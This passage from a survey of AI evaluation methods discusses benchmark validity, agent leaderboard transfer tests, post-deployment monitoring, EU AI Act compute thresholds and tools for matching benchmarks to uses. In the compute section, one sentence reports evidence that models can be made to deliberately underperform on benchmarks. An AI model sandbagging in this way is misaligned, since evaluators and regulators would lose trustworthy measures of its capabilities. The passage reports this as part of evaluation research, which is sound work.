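Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon they are measuring, exclude unrelated skills, choose representative questions, explain the limits of reused data, check for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. They illustrate these recommendations with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Its developers wrote new problems, had people check them, and reported variation between runs. But they did not analyse the models' errors or keep a set of problems secret, and later models did markedly worse on new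 problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want a clearer account of what it shows about logical reasoning.

Other proposals concern what evaluators publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines 730 recommendations from 52 studies into a framework that covers a test from design to publication. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for results on individual questions in a standard format. Outsiders can use such data for analyses that are impossible with averages alone, such as counting the answers that flip after compression or reweighting questions to match users' preferences. Evaluators who also publish the questions would need to replace them regularly, because developers may train on them.

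### Ranking agents by how well results transfer

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, researchers between 1900 and 1950 judged the validity of an educational test mainly by how well its scores predicted a separate criterion. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) want to apply this idea to leaderboards for agents. Their examples come from AssetOpsBench, in which agents help to maintain industrial equipment.

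They propose three tests of whether a ranking holds in new situations:

- **Held-out scenarios:** rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
- **New subsets:** rank them on all but one type of task or equipment, such as hydraulic pumps, and check the ranking on the one left out.
- **Altered requests:** reword the tasks, rename equipment, shift dates or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking survives.

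The correlation between two rankings describes a set of agents, so a single agent does not have one. To rank individual agents, Patel and colleagues suggest a score that penalises inconsistency:

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar{Y} - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the agent's average result on the original benchmark, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests. $\mathrm{IQR}$ is the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its results on single scenarios. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are still undecided.

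Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.02 and the last term is the same for every agent. One agent averages 0.80 and ranks 1st, 9th and 8th on the three tests. Another averages 0.75 and ranks 3rd, 3rd and 4th. The penalties are about 0.07 and 0.01, so the steadier agent scores higher, 0.74 to 0.73 before the last term. Since the score uses ranks from the new situations, a fair test of its predictions would need other scenarios that were not used to compute it.

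Patel and colleagues ran no new experiment. Their most direct evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which compared a public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation. For planning tasks, the rank correlation across 20 teams was 0.69, though ties may have weakened it because the public scores took only eight different values. For carrying out tasks, the correlation across 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95 per cent interval too wide to be informative (−0.64 to 0.45).

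They commit to declaring their position refuted unless a controlled experiment meets four conditions, but some of these are easy to meet. One requires the correlation between old and new rankings to be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. Noise alone could produce this in a small experiment. Another requires the ten best agents under the new score and the ten best by average to have a Jaccard overlap (shared agents divided by all agents on either list) below 0.85. Replacing a single agent is enough, because it reduces the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82.

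Passing all three tests would show that a ranking holds on other benchmark tasks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their measures to outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

### Evaluation after release

Evidence of that kind has to come from systems in use. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2025) take transport, aerospace and medicine as models for AI evaluation. They argue that measures must reflect real-world performance, that evaluators must keep refining them, and that this work needs institutions and shared norms. Benchmark authors would then have to revise a test when an incident reveals a failure it missed, and check whether the new version would have given a warning.

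Incident reports can reveal a problem that no test covered, but they rarely show how common it is, because a hundred reports could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Estimating a rate requires monitoring a random sample of conversations, like those that deployment simulation uses. Outside evaluators usually depend on the provider for these rates.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

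The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Evaluators can establish this with benchmarks and other technical methods, but a model is also "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations.

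The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold to this class, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

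A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just above the threshold. If a better training method achieves the same capabilities with half the computation, the model falls below the threshold.

Compute's main advantage is that a provider can estimate it before training starts, when no benchmark score exists. It is also harder to manipulate than a test result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks, including evidence that developers can make a model deliberately underperform. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) supports using compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, but not to decide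 which safeguards a model needs.

HELM's results from 2022 show how such a filter can work. Parameter count did not predict accuracy well across model families, but every model that won clearly more than half of its comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. A threshold at that size would have kept all the strongest models, along with some weak ones. But it would soon have become outdated, because a year later the best model on one HELM Lite scenario was Yi, with 34 billion parameters.

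Sara Hooker criticises compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. More efficient training lets capable models stay below a fixed threshold, and as developers train with more compute, models above it may no longer be among the most advanced. A model can also improve by using more compute when it answers, which the training total does not include. A developer who wants to avoid the extra duties can stop training just below the threshold.

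Most of the evidence for compute as a predictor concerns capabilities, but harm also depends on who uses a model and for what. This limitation matters less if crossing the compute threshold only triggers further evaluation, much as a ship-or-test rule sends uncertain product changes to an online test. It is more serious when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the Commission has to notice it by other means.

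### A model without a single outcome

A general-purpose model has no single outcome against which to validate a score. Bommasani and colleagues proposed addressing this by combining results from many tasks with direct study of the model, and HELM put much of that proposal into practice. But an average over many tasks does not show that the score is valid for any one of them.

Wallach and colleagues treat validity as specific to a context, so evidence from one use does not automatically apply to another. On this view, a general-purpose model needs a separate validation for each important use. This would take a lot of work, most of which would fall to the people who adapt the model.

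Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, try to reduce that cost with a search tool. A user describes an intended use, and within about five seconds the tool retrieves relevant questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user can then see what a general score leaves out. Changing "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduces the number of relevant questions, so a high programming score may be weak evidence of skill in Go. Rankings can also conflict within a subject. Some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came almost last on sentence-completion questions.

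The tool worked less well for specific uses. According to an automatic grader, 89 per cent of the retrieved questions were at least partly relevant for broad topics such as law, compared with 56 per cent for applications such as giving tips on winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest that few existing questions fit such requests. Someone with an unusual application would still have to write new tests.

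Some outcomes matter in almost every use, such as whether a model makes up tool results, and a provider can validate forecasts of these outcomes across all users. For other outcomes, a company that knows how it will use a model can collect evidence for that use. Regulators don't yet know most of a model's uses when they have to decide whether it needs closer scrutiny, so they may continue to rely on crude measures such as training compute.
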